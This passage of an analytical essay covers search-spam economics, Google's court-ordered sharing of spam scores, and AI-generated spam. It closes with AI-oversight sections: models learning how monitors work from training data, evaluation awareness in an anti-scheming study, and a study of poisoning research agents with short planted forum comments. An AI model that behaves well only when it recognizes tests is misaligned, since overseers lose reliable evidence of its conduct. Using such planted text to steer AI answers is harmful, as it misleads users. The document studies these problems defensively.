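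Researchers found 2.7 million spam results, which led through 27,000 doorways to about 7,500 shops. At least 52 separate campaigns were involved. At its peak, spam made up 31% to 42% of the top 100 results for the five worst-affected brands. It was less common in the top ten, but reached 23% there for Beats by Dre headphones.

Google responded mainly by marking a result with the warning "This site may be hacked" or by pushing it down the rankings. It put the warning on only 2.5% of the spam results, partly because it usually warned only about a site's home page, while the spam sat on other pages. Extending the warning to every spam page on the sites it had already marked would have covered 49% more results. The warnings also came late. Where the researchers could date a warning, the doorway had been running for 13 to 32 days on average before Google marked it.

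To see whether any of this hurt sales, the researchers placed test orders. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so if one test order got number 500 and another a week later got 570, customers had started about 70 orders in between. Some would have given up before paying, so the method overestimates sales. The clearest success was against a campaign they called KEY. In December 2013 most of its results fell out of the top 100, and Google put warnings on half of the rest. Orders dropped, and the shops stopped processing them. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had caused this or whether KEY had given up for its own reasons. Another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost nothing in the top ten for most of March 2014 but hundreds of results further down, and its orders held steady.

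The brands could instead get a court to seize a shop's domain name. They seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years, but only 3.9% of the shops in the study. A seized shop had usually been open for seven to ten weeks. A new domain costs a few dollars, and Wang and colleagues estimated that seizing one costs 50 to 100 times as much. Of the 290 seized shops they observed, 187 reopened at another address, typically within a week or two. The owners of one fake Chanel shop moved visitors to a new domain before the old one was seized.

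That shop had 93,509 visits in July and August 2014, and about one visit in 151 led to an order, which makes roughly 620 orders. The researchers mention a counterfeit handbag that costs $20 to make and sells for $250. At that margin, the shop would have made up to $2,300 a day before other costs. In the toy model of spam profits, a seizure after seven weeks hardly matters to such a shop, especially as it takes away only the domain name, the cheapest part of the business. The doorways and their rankings are harder to replace, and only Google could make them worthless.

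User feedback may also have been weaker here than with omelets, because some people who search for "cheap louis vuitton" presumably want a fake. They would click, stay and buy, so they would look like satisfied users to Google.

### Product reviews, 2022 to 2023

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), which prompted most of the recent headlines, looked at pages that are harder to classify. The researchers collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" from Google (through Startpage, which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They did this in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on a simple research engine that matches words in a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

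Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Google, 42% from Bing and 18% from the research engine, compared with 2.35% of the whole collection. The research engine is a fairer baseline than the collection, because any search for reviews will return more affiliate links than average. Even so, part of the gap between Google and the research engine arises because Google was better at finding reviews, which made up 54% of its results and 39% of the research engine's. On average, higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links and simpler, more repetitive text.

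The researchers also sorted the most frequent sites by hand. They classed 9% as spam on Google, 23% on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo. Another 16% on Google were "review farms", which publish shallow product lists in bulk. The two people who sorted the sites disagreed over 12 of them, always about whether a site was a review farm or something better or worse. A spam filter will also have trouble drawing a line that two specialists with time to look can't agree on.

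Over the year, spam sites usually disappeared quickly, especially after Google updated its ranking. Review farms often disappeared too, but many came back. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell after Google's updates in September, February and April, and rose slowly between updates. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that the updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect. They also found somewhat less affiliate spam in Google's results at the end of the year than at the start, while the text on the pages grew more repetitive on all three engines.

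Many headlines reported that Google was getting worse. In Gizmodo's *You're Not Imagining It*, a Google spokesperson replied that the study looked only at product reviews and had found Google improving and ahead of other engines. Google's public liaison for search added that the study's chart of common sites showed two spam sites at the start and one at the end (Search Engine Roundtable, 2024). Google is right about the direction, but a change from two sites to one is too small to show much, and the count excludes the review farms, which were the more persistent problem.

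Reviews also show a limit of user feedback. Someone who buys a pair of headphones because a review called it the best of ten, and finds it acceptable, may never learn that the reviewer tested none of them, and the click data will record a satisfied visitor. An overseer who has to judge an AI system's answer without being able to check it is in much the same position. With reviews, the problem arose even though the writers were ordinary people with no great advantage in ability over their readers.

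The same team found a similar problem in video. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) collected YouTube reviews of several thousand products through three search engines and judged at least a third of the reviews to be spam or low quality. A program could accurately tell these from better videos by looking only at short sequences of words in the subtitles. So simple tools could detect at least some of the spam that got through.

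### Checking Google since 2024

Repeated measurements of this kind are still rare. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025), which compares Google, Bing and Apple on coding advice, reports that hardly any earlier research had tried to monitor search quality.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) is the nearest thing to a follow-up, but it studies data voids, which are searches for which the web has little reliable material, such as a phrase that only conspiracy theorists use. Google completed three broad ranking updates and two spam updates during the study, and none of them had a large effect on the average quality of the sites it returned. Many searches still led to poor sites after Google stopped showing a low-quality warning for them. An average could hide improvements on particular searches, and unreliable sites are not necessarily spam. Still, the result fits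 the view that Google's corrections reach common searches before rare ones.

Outside checks on Google's search results may be getting harder. Since September 2026, Google has been serving altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings, according to trade-press reports cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026). One tracking company put the affected share at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. These are second-hand reports from an industry that depends on such tracking. If they are accurate, the change hinders both spammers who test their tricks against live results and researchers who use programs to collect results.

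### Where economic pressure worked

Google did best against crude spam. It reported that by 2020, sites with machine-generated or copied text had fallen by more than 80% in about two years, and that hacked spam fell by 70% in 2021. These are Google's own figures, but the product-review study also found that outright spam sites seldom lasted. Spam persisted on the most profitable searches, as did commercial content that was close enough to the rules to be hard to call spam.

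Profit explains well where spam appeared. During the months of the counterfeit study, Google applied the same methods to every brand, yet spam peaked at 42% of the top 100 results for Moncler jackets and 1.3% for Clarisonic, a maker of face-cleaning brushes. The researchers identified 38 campaigns selling fake Moncler and six selling fake Clarisonic. Large campaigns also sold many brands at once, so they could shift to another when one ran into trouble.

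Profit is a weaker explanation of why Google let so much spam stand. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) infiltrated a network of hacked sites that spammers used to manipulate search results. They were surprised to find that the network was modest in size and its membership changed little, which suggested that nobody was putting much pressure on it. Its operators mostly changed their methods to suit whichever scam was profitable. They survived more by escaping Google's full attention than by outwitting it, so the survival of spam is poor evidence that spammers were the more skilled side.

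Search companies may also have mixed incentives. The Noisy Channel's *Q&A with Amit Singhal* covers a 2008 talk by Google's head of search quality. In the comments, someone who had worked on search at Microsoft noted that a search engine's own advertising business often earns fees when spam succeeds. The commenter did not allege a conspiracy, but doubted that the contest with spammers could end unless there was less money in it.

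Economic pressure works on spammers because they lose money on failed attempts and stop when it runs out. A model in training spends no money of its own on failed attempts, so a developer can't discourage it in the same way. Even in search, economic pressure has limits. An affiliate site that publishes shallow reviews may break no rule, and it earns a commission on every sale for as long as it keeps its ranking.

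## The court order to share Google's spam scores

Google keeps most of its spam detection secret, so outsiders can seldom tell how much the secrecy matters. In the antitrust case where Kim and Nayak described the ranking system, the court ordered Google to give rivals a spam score for every page in its index. Google has appealed, and one of its public arguments is that spammers would gain a great deal if the scores leaked.

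### What Google has to hand over

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to make it the default search engine on their devices, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. These contracts brought Google far more searches than its rivals, and search engines use data from searches to determine which pages to fetch and how often.

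Mehta chose the remedies in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025. Witnesses from DuckDuckGo and OpenAI had described an "80–20 problem", in which a company with enough money can fairly soon build an index that answers 80% of searches, but the other 20% depend on obscure pages that the company may not know exist. Mehta concluded that data from Google's index would help rivals find these pages sooner.

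The plaintiffs, the US Department of Justice and dozens of states, also wanted each page's popularity and quality scores, and any other important ranking signal that a technical committee might name later. Mehta refused these requests. He found that quality scores came mostly from the pages themselves and from Google's engineering, and that the plaintiffs had not shown how much of the popularity score came from user data.

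Mehta kept the spam score in the order because it would help rivals avoid fetching worthless pages. Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo had testified that his company would use such scores immediately to "plug holes". Mehta had excluded the popularity score partly because the evidence didn't establish how far it depended on user data. He conceded in a footnote that the same was true of the spam score, so its inclusion rests mainly on its usefulness to rivals.

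The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, requires Google to share the following index data with "qualified competitors", at marginal cost:

- an identifier for each document in the web index, with a note of which documents Google considers duplicates
- a map from each identifier to the page's web address
- the time Google first saw the address
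- the time Google last crawled it
- its spam score
- a device-type flag, which helps rivals find pages suited to mobile phones.

After the September opinion, Search Engine Roundtable collected summaries by SEO practitioners that also list popularity among the data attached to each page. The plaintiffs had asked for popularity data, but the final list contains neither popularity nor quality scores.

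Google must also share the user data behind two of its ranking models at least twice, after removing anything that could identify people. It does not have to share its algorithms or ranking signals. The judgment lets rivals obtain Google's search results for a time, but only for searches by human users in the United States, so rivals can't use this service to run millions of automated test searches.

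A qualified competitor has to meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete. It may not sell the data or pass it on without permission. Google wanted rivals to prove every year that they still qualified, and its lawyers warned that the "incentives for mischief" would be enormous. The plaintiffs called this red tape and preferred audits prompted by suspicion. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the judgment, Mehta sided with Google because an audit might come only after the damage was done.

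### The case for secrecy

Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, wrote in a sworn statement in January 2026 that "fighting spam depends on obscurity", and that an anti-spam signal loses its value once outsiders know about it. She was concerned that someone would steal the data from one of Google's rivals, or leak it. She didn't claim that the rivals would spam Google themselves. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes her statement at length.

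She said that spammers already buy or hack legitimate websites and replace the contents with spam. With the scores, they could look for pages that Google considers low-risk and take over those first. Users would then see more deceptive pages, and Google's reputation would suffer.

In the toy model of spam profits, the spammer loses money on the average site when one site in ten escapes early removal, and makes a profit when two in ten do. Leaked scores could make that difference by helping him choose sites that last, even though Google would catch any particular site as quickly as before. The scores wouldn't have to be a perfect guide to make spam profitable. If they let him find only long-lived sites, he would make $4,000 on each.

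A large leak could also let spammers copy part of the detector. The data would pair billions of web addresses with Google's spam scores, and anyone can download the pages. A spammer could train a model to predict the score from the page, then test new spam on this copy until it passed. The copy would be imperfect, since Google may use information that isn't on the page, but spammers could test on it at almost no cost and without alerting Google.

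### The plaintiffs' answer and the court's

Before the ruling, the plaintiffs argued in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) that Google could share its index data "Without Undue Burden Or Risk Of Reverse Engineering". Most of that dispute was about rivals copying Google's ranking, which takes customers from Google. Spammers evading the ranking are a different danger because they also harm the people who search.

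Mehta never decided whether the popularity and quality scores would allow reverse engineering, because he had excluded them on other grounds. He accepted that the remaining data would reveal some proprietary information, but thought the intrusion would be minimal. He noted that Google had shared comparable data with Yahoo Japan under a 2010 agreement, which weakens any claim that such data can never safely leave Google. But Google chose that partner and negotiated the terms, whereas the judgment opens the data to every qualifying company, and each additional copy could be stolen.

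Excluding the ranking signals may also protect less than it seems to. Notes of Nayak's call, published by the US Department of Justice, include the claim that a rival could closely approximate Google without those signals. Google used this claim to argue against sharing user data. If the claim is right, keeping a formula secret gives limited protection once outsiders have enough examples of its output.

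### Where the order stands

In January 2026, Google asked Mehta to suspend the sharing of data and search results during its appeal. It agreed to carry out the rest of the judgment, including a one-year limit on default contracts, according to Storyboard18's *Google seeks delay on sharing search data as it appeals antitrust ruling* (2026). Mehta refused for now on 7 May, saying that any sharing was still months away and that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm it might do. The plaintiffs must tell the court 45 days before sharing begins, and Google may then ask again.

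At that time the plaintiffs thought sharing might be possible in the autumn or winter. But preparations have been slow. In October, Google complained that the government's plans went beyond the order (Dreid 2026, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). At a hearing on 30 October, Mehta expressed concern that the preparations were still dragging on (Koenig 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

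Google wants the appeals court to reverse the monopoly verdict (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants the court to uphold the verdict but overturn Mehta's decision to let Google keep paying Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The judges will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

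Google faces a similar demand in Europe. In July 2026 the European Commission specified the anonymised data that Google must share with other search services, including AI services that search the web. The data covers queries, clicks, views and rankings. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed against this order too.

### How much the secret is worth

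Reid's statement supported Google's request to suspend the order. Google was trying to show that the order would cause irreversible harm, so she had a reason to describe the danger in strong terms. The rivals who testified that the data would be useful also had an interest, because they hoped to receive it.

Her claim that an anti-spam signal loses its value once outsiders know about it is too strong as a general rule. Gyöngyi and his colleagues published TrustRank in 2004, and a spammer who read their paper still needed links from trusted sites. Such a defence works because the signal is hard to fake. But if a rule flags pages above some number of repeated words, a spammer who knows the number can stay just below it. Google uses more than 100 signals, and some would probably lose much less value than others if published.

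Spammers also learn a lot without a leak. They can test tricks on throwaway sites, as Marinos described, and anyone can see which pages rank well. Google evidently hasn't judged a page near the top of a competitive search to be spam, so the page's site is already an obvious target. Without access to Google's scores, the counterfeit campaigns of 2013 found thousands of hacked sites that ranked well. The scores would help spammers most with pages that seldom appear in results, where they now have to guess.

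But testing in public is slow. For each test, a spammer needs a page, has to wait for Google to crawl it, and then needs some way to tell whether the spam filter or something else caused a poor ranking. A leak of the scores would reveal this for billions of pages at once. Since September 2026, Google has reportedly served altered results to suspected rank trackers, which suggests that it also considers large-scale testing a threat.

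The leaked scores would gradually go out of date. Business Standard describes the order as requiring a one-time snapshot, whereas the plaintiffs had asked for regular deliveries of index data. Google can crawl a hacked page again and give it a new score, or change how it calculates the scores. A snapshot would therefore help spammers most in the first months, and in choosing old, reputable sites whose standing changes slowly. Google would still have its engineers, its user data and its control over the rankings, so it could probably recover from a leak, though the setback would be serious.

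### What an AI system knows about its overseer

AI developers also benefit when the system they oversee doesn't know how they check it. They have less control over this than Google does, because a language model learns from a large part of the public internet, and its training data may include papers that explain how monitors work and what they miss. The model may therefore have learned this information before anyone starts to monitor it, whereas a spammer has to look for it. Developers can filter these papers out of the training data or stop publishing them, but not publishing them also makes it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes in the monitors. Mehta's compromise, which gives vetted recipients access under security rules, is one way to share a defence without publishing it.

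Developers do have one source of information that Google lacks, because they can test the same model in thousands of invented situations, whereas Google can't rerun a spammer. This works only if the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. A model that can recognize when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave well only during tests. The counterfeit sellers did something similar when they cloaked their pages from Google's crawler.

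Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this problem with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They built test situations in which a model could take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. After this training, covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases.

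The researchers also read the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, for signs that a model thought it was being tested. Such signs became more common after the training against deception. The researchers found evidence that models' belief that they were being tested made them take fewer covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests.

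A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model recognizes a share a of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at its normal rate m in the others. The tests then show a rate of

(1 − a) × m,

so the true rate is 1/(1 − a) times the measured one. If a is 20%, for example, a measured rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 1.25%. At 90%, the true rate would be ten times the measured one.

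On these assumptions, awareness hides little misconduct when models rarely recognize tests and a great deal when they often do. But the share a is hard to measure. A count of written remarks is too low if a model recognizes a test without mentioning it, and overstates the effect if the model mentions the possibility and then ignores it. Apollo's tests were also artificial, so a remark that a situation looks like a test may sometimes be just a good guess.

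Developers can make their tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of actual use. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they built a second crawler that behaved more like a human visitor. But developers have to remove every clue the model could notice, and a model more capable than its overseers may notice clues they missed.

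## Generative AI on both sides of web search, 2023 to 2026

A leak of Google's spam scores would let spammers copy part of its detector, but generative AI has already given them a tool with wider uses. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, spammers who wanted original, readable text had to pay someone to write it. Now they can rent a language model to write it for a few dollars. Search companies had used machine learning against spam for years, so web search since 2023 is a fair test of what happens when attackers get cheap access to much of the defender's technology.

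### What cheap text does to a spammer's profits

For *DeGenTWeb*, a study of machine-written websites, He and Govindan (2026) needed sites of known origin to train a detector. They had language models write new text for about 15 pages on each of 1,172 sites, as many as their $300 budget allowed. That is less than 2 cents a page, whereas Kim remembered content farms paying 50 cents an article.

In the toy model of spam profits, a site breaks even after c / v days, where c is its setup cost and v is its daily revenue. If AI cuts c from $2,000 to $200 and v stays at $200, the break-even point drops from 10 days to 1, so Google has to catch the site within a day to keep the spammer from making money.

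Google can hardly do that by looking for sites that already rank, so it has to stop most of them from ranking at all. Suppose a share x of spam sites slips past its filters and earns money for T days, while the rest earn nothing. The average profit per site is then

x × v × T − c,

and spam pays whenever x is greater than c / (v × T). If T is 30 days and a site costs $2,000, the filters can miss one site in three before spam becomes profitable. If a site costs $200, they can miss only one in thirty. Whenever the cost of a site falls tenfold, the share that the filters miss has to fall tenfold as well.

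The real change is probably smaller, because all spammers can buy cheap text and they compete for the same visitors. If ten times as many sites share the same visits, each earns $20 a day instead of $200, and the break-even point goes back to 10 days. Google would have ten times as many sites to filter, but users might see no more spam than before.

AI also doesn't make links from trusted sites cheaper. If text accounts for $500 of the $2,000 and links for the rest, free text only lowers the cost to $1,500 and the break-even point to 7.5 days. The $200 site is a realistic threat mainly where a page can rank on its text alone, such as in rare searches with few good pages.

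### How much of the web is machine-written, and how much of it ranks

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages dated January 2019 to August 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. To correct for AI detectors' mistakes, the researchers estimated the detectors' error rates on texts of known origin and on pages archived before 2022, when hardly any web text came from language models. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. This share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

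The researchers also grouped websites by PageRank. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group (about 900 of the best-connected sites) and on 27.5% in the bottom group, which contains 90% of all sites. Most of the new text is therefore on sites that would rank low if search engines used only links. Much of this text isn't spam. The poorly connected sites include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor, and the owner of an honest business doesn't deceive anyone by using a model to describe it. A Google spokesperson quoted in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) also said that not all content made with AI is spam.

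Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the share of new articles written mainly by AI has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The figure comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency, which ran 55,400 English-language articles through three detectors. This can be consistent with the finding of faster growth, because Graphite counts new articles, while Visokay and colleagues count all the pages that exist at a given date. If half of new pages are machine-written, the total share keeps rising towards a half even if the share among new pages stays flat. This probably explains only part of the faster growth since 2025. AI text may also be spreading on pages that are not articles, or through edits to older pages.

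He and Govindan come closer than either study to measuring what people see when they search. Between February and August 2025, they ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing and examined the sites in the top 20 results. They classed 13.6% of these sites as mostly machine-written, and about two thirds of the searches returned at least one such site. The true share is probably higher, because their detector misses text from the newest models. A commercial detector that can recognize such text would have cost more than 300 times as much.

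The best available figure for Google also comes from Graphite. An earlier Graphite report classed 14% of the top-ranking pages as AI-written and 86% as human-written, according to eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*. If about half of new articles are machine-written, Google may be keeping most of them out of its top results, but the gap also reflects the age of the pages. Many top results are older than ChatGPT, so even an engine that ignored authorship would return a smaller share of AI pages than is found among new articles.

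A smaller study, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), classed 9.84% of the sites in Bing's results as mostly machine-written, compared with 10.08% of sites that Common Crawl first visited in 2024 or 2025. The share was only 4.30% in a random sample from Common Crawl, but that sample went back to 2020, so the lower figure is weak evidence that Bing favours such sites. The study also found no significant sign that Bing ranked machine-written sites lower than others. Bing apparently did little to filter them, and the evidence that Google does more is indirect.

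### The rules of March 2024

In September 2023, Google removed the words "written by people" from its guidance on helpful content. Lily Ray, an SEO consultant, recalls in a column for the trade publication Search Engine Journal that many people took this as permission to publish AI text in bulk. In March 2024, Google introduced three new spam policies, on expired domains, parasite SEO and "scaled content abuse". Google defines scaled content abuse as generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created".

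Under this rule, Google doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote a page, which would be difficult because even a good detector wrongly flags many sites. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are mostly machine-written. If a detector catches all of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about one in six flagged sites is a false positive. But Google now has to judge whether pages help users, and it can only do that through indirect measures.

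Spammers who publish in bulk also give the defender more evidence. When He and Govindan's method judged a site by a single page, it missed 15.2% of machine-written sites. With 15 pages from each site, it missed 1.5% and flagged fewer human-written sites by mistake. The detector was no better at classifying any one page, but its errors on different pages partly cancelled out. A spammer with a thousand pages can't easily avoid this, whatever model he uses to write them.

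Google introduced the policies with a core update, its name for a broad revision of the ranking system. It said the update reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. As with the claim that 99% of visits were spam-free, Google supplied both the figure and the definition of quality.

### One spam update in 2025, four in 2026

Google released one spam update in 2025 and four in the first nine months of 2026, in March, June, August and September. The August update began 55 days after the June one, and the September update began 37 days after the August one, according to the dates in Search Engine Journal's *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out* (2026). The September update took almost two weeks to roll out, while the June and August updates each took two or three days. Google would not say what share of searches the September update affected, according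 to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026).

Google staff said at an event in Barcelona that autumn that they were releasing more spam updates because there was so much more new content, according to a summary by John Campbell, who works in SEO, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable (2026). They also said that the spam team was now using AI to help catch more spam, and that Google had based new filters on user feedback. Gary Illyes of Google warned that scaled content was becoming more of a problem than link spam.

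Google attributes the higher number of updates to heavier spam attacks. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the count depends partly on what Google decides to announce. Its automatic systems work against spam all the time, and it uses the name "spam update" only for notable improvements to them. Illyes also said that Google filters out 40 billion spam pages a day, but Google had already given that figure for 2020. The number is probably out of date, since the amount of spam is unlikely to have stayed the same for six years.

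Even four updates a year would not by themselves make cheap spam unprofitable. If Google removed spam only during updates, a site launched at a random time would last six months on average with one update a year, and about 45 days with four evenly spaced ones. A site that costs $200 and earns $200 a day would make a profit of $8,800 in 45 days. The filters that run every day therefore have to catch most of the spam, and the updates matter because they improve those filters. To find out whether Google is keeping up, someone would have to count the spam in the results for a fixed set of searches month after month, as Bevendorff and colleagues did in 2022 and 2023.

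Google had not released another spam update by 4 December 2026, 71 days after the September update began, so the intervals between spam updates had stopped getting shorter. Search Engine Roundtable's weekly summary of search news published that day, *Google AI Click Data Is Here* (2026), mentions no new spam update. Google did complete a core update on 24 November, and on the same day it announced another for December. It said the December update would improve results for longer, more complex questions and for people who use personalized search (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update*).

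Core updates can hurt bulk publishers too. In November, Ray published a chart of six sites that were quickly losing visibility for sections with thousands of pages built from one template, such as a page for every telephone area code. The sites' main product pages held steady, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (2026). Ray did not name the sites, and six examples can't show how many similar sites escaped. She said the update hit the same practices that had hurt sites "for years", which suggests that Google's older methods still work against at least some of the new spam.

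### The hot-dog champion

Many Google results now appear below an AI Overview, a short answer that a language model writes from pages it has retrieved. AI Overviews appear on more than 80% of searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). Google also offers AI Mode, which gives written answers and lets users ask follow-up questions. These answers give spammers another target, because a spammer can now succeed even if nobody visits his page, as long as the answer repeats what he wrote.

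Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, tested this by publishing an article on his own website claiming he was a champion hot-dog eater. By the next day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim (Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). The BBC also reported similar tactics involving medical supplements and retirement finances.

Germain had chosen an easy case. Probably nobody else had written about his hot-dog eating, so nothing contradicted him, as often happens with data voids. His page might also have topped an ordinary list of results for the same search. But someone who clicked on it would have seen that the only evidence was Germain's own website, which is much easier to overlook in an AI answer.

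AI answers may also weaken the feedback Google gets from clicks. If an AI answer is wrong but sounds plausible, people may leave just as they would after a correct one. Google can still track which links people click inside its answers and read the complaints they send, but people who don't know they were misled won't complain.

On 15 May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. The old definition mentioned only attempts to make content rank highly. Schwartz quotes both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google said it was only clarifying rules it already enforced.

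### Thirteen words in a forum

Germain needed a website of his own. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech, examined whether a single comment on someone else's site would be enough. It tested "deep-research agents", which take a question, run many web searches and write a report with sources. For many topics, these agents kept returning to the same few pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit discussions. Sites with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of all the pages the agents retrieved.

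The researchers tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions about 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and dating apps. All three used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers' software intercepted the search results before they reached the agent. If a chosen page was among them, the software added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business, leaving the live web unchanged. The researchers then checked whether the agent's report named that product or business.

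| Agent | Reports that retrieved the page | Share of those that named the invention | Share of all reports that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The range most often quoted from the study, 38% to 51%, is in the middle column and covers only reports for which the agent had retrieved the altered page. Among all reports, the rate was 22% to 37%, which is still high for one sentence on one page. The sentence had an advantage, though, because the agents in this test read only the short excerpts that search engines display, typically about 25 words long. In another test, the researchers gave the agents full Reddit discussions and added a passage of about 130 words to up to three of the discussions. The passage made up less than 4% of the text retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the reports for which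 the agent had retrieved it named the invention.

The attack's success varied a lot by topic. STORM never recommended the invented cryptocurrency investment, even when it had retrieved the altered page, but it named the invented roadside-assistance service every time. For supplements, the agents seldom returned to the same user-written page, so the attack had almost no pages to target. The researchers later tested Co-STORM on a wider set of 460 supplement questions from online forums, and it recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

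These results may not carry over to the products most people use. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without putting false text on the live web, which they considered unethical, so they only counted the sources those agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. Planted recommendations are likely to be profitable on the topics studied, and the researchers assumed a planted comment would stay up long enough for a search engine to find it. Stronger models than GPT-4o-mini may also be more likely to discount planted text.

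### What the defences cost

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they studied stops the attack without making reports worse, but the simplest one, ignoring sites with user-written content, only slightly reduced measured quality. When they blocked eight such sites, Co-STORM used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and the average score that a model gave the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that the score mostly reflects how well the report is written and misses the value of first-hand advice. They may be right, but they did not measure that loss of value.

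An agent could also have a language model check each piece of retrieved text for signs of manipulation. This would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if the agent checked only user-written pages, and by 33% to 61% if it checked everything. The researchers give no detection rate, so this defence may work better than their conclusion implies. An increase of 7% is small if the check catches most planted text.

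Detectors that use less compute did badly. The researchers tried a version of Binoculars, the detector that He and Govindan used to classify websites. Given one excerpt with planted text and one without, it would identify the one with planted text about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. He and Govindan had at least 15 pages of prose from each site, but a planted comment may be the only sentence its author writes. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because the attack changed so little. A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more than two clean reports on related questions resembled each other.

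Search engines can use the "nofollow" mark to discount links in blog comments. A language model that reads a Reddit discussion has no equally simple way to separate the site's reputation from an anonymous commenter's. Zhang told 404 Media that the models treat a random comment and an article from a government website "almost the same" (404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*).

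AI companies depend on the people who moderate these sites, many of them volunteers. A Reddit forum on biohacking banned discussion of peptides, which some people take as supplements, because its moderators couldn't keep up with fake posts from sellers. Moderators can delete a planted comment, but they don't have Google's staff or data, and Zhang pointed out that they can hardly forbid people to recommend a restaurant. Google can decide which pages its answers use, but it doesn't moderate Reddit.

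### Lists that put their own publisher first

Some evidence suggests that Google can resist a cruder form of manipulation. Many companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put their own first, hoping that AI answers will repeat the recommendation. Ray found that AI Overviews were citing such lists 38% less (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). She also examined 100 searches for business software. In 83% of the AI answers that cited a self-ranking list, Google did not recommend the list's publisher.

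The 83% figure doesn't by itself show that Google discounts self-praise. If a list names ten products and Google's answer picks two of them at random, it will leave out the publisher's product 80% of the time. The figure would show discounting only if Google's answers usually name a larger share of the products on each list.

The 38% fall may have happened because Google demoted the lists, but companies may also have taken some of them down after the rule change in May, or AI Overviews may have started to cite fewer pages of every kind. A comparison with independent product lists over the same period would help to distinguish these explanations. Ray also has a commercial interest, because consultancies like hers sell help to companies that Google has penalized. She writes only that Google "appears" to have started reducing the effect of these lists.

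Even if Google did cause the whole fall, we could infer little from it about planted comments. Google can see who stands to gain from a list on a company's own website, so it can discount the list without judging whether the recommendation is true. People who plant comments hide their interest, and the comments read like ordinary advice. Google has not said how it will enforce its new rule in such cases, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Google has added labels to some of the Reddit material in AI Overviews, but readers still have to decide whether to believe that material.

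## Training a model against an imperfect grader

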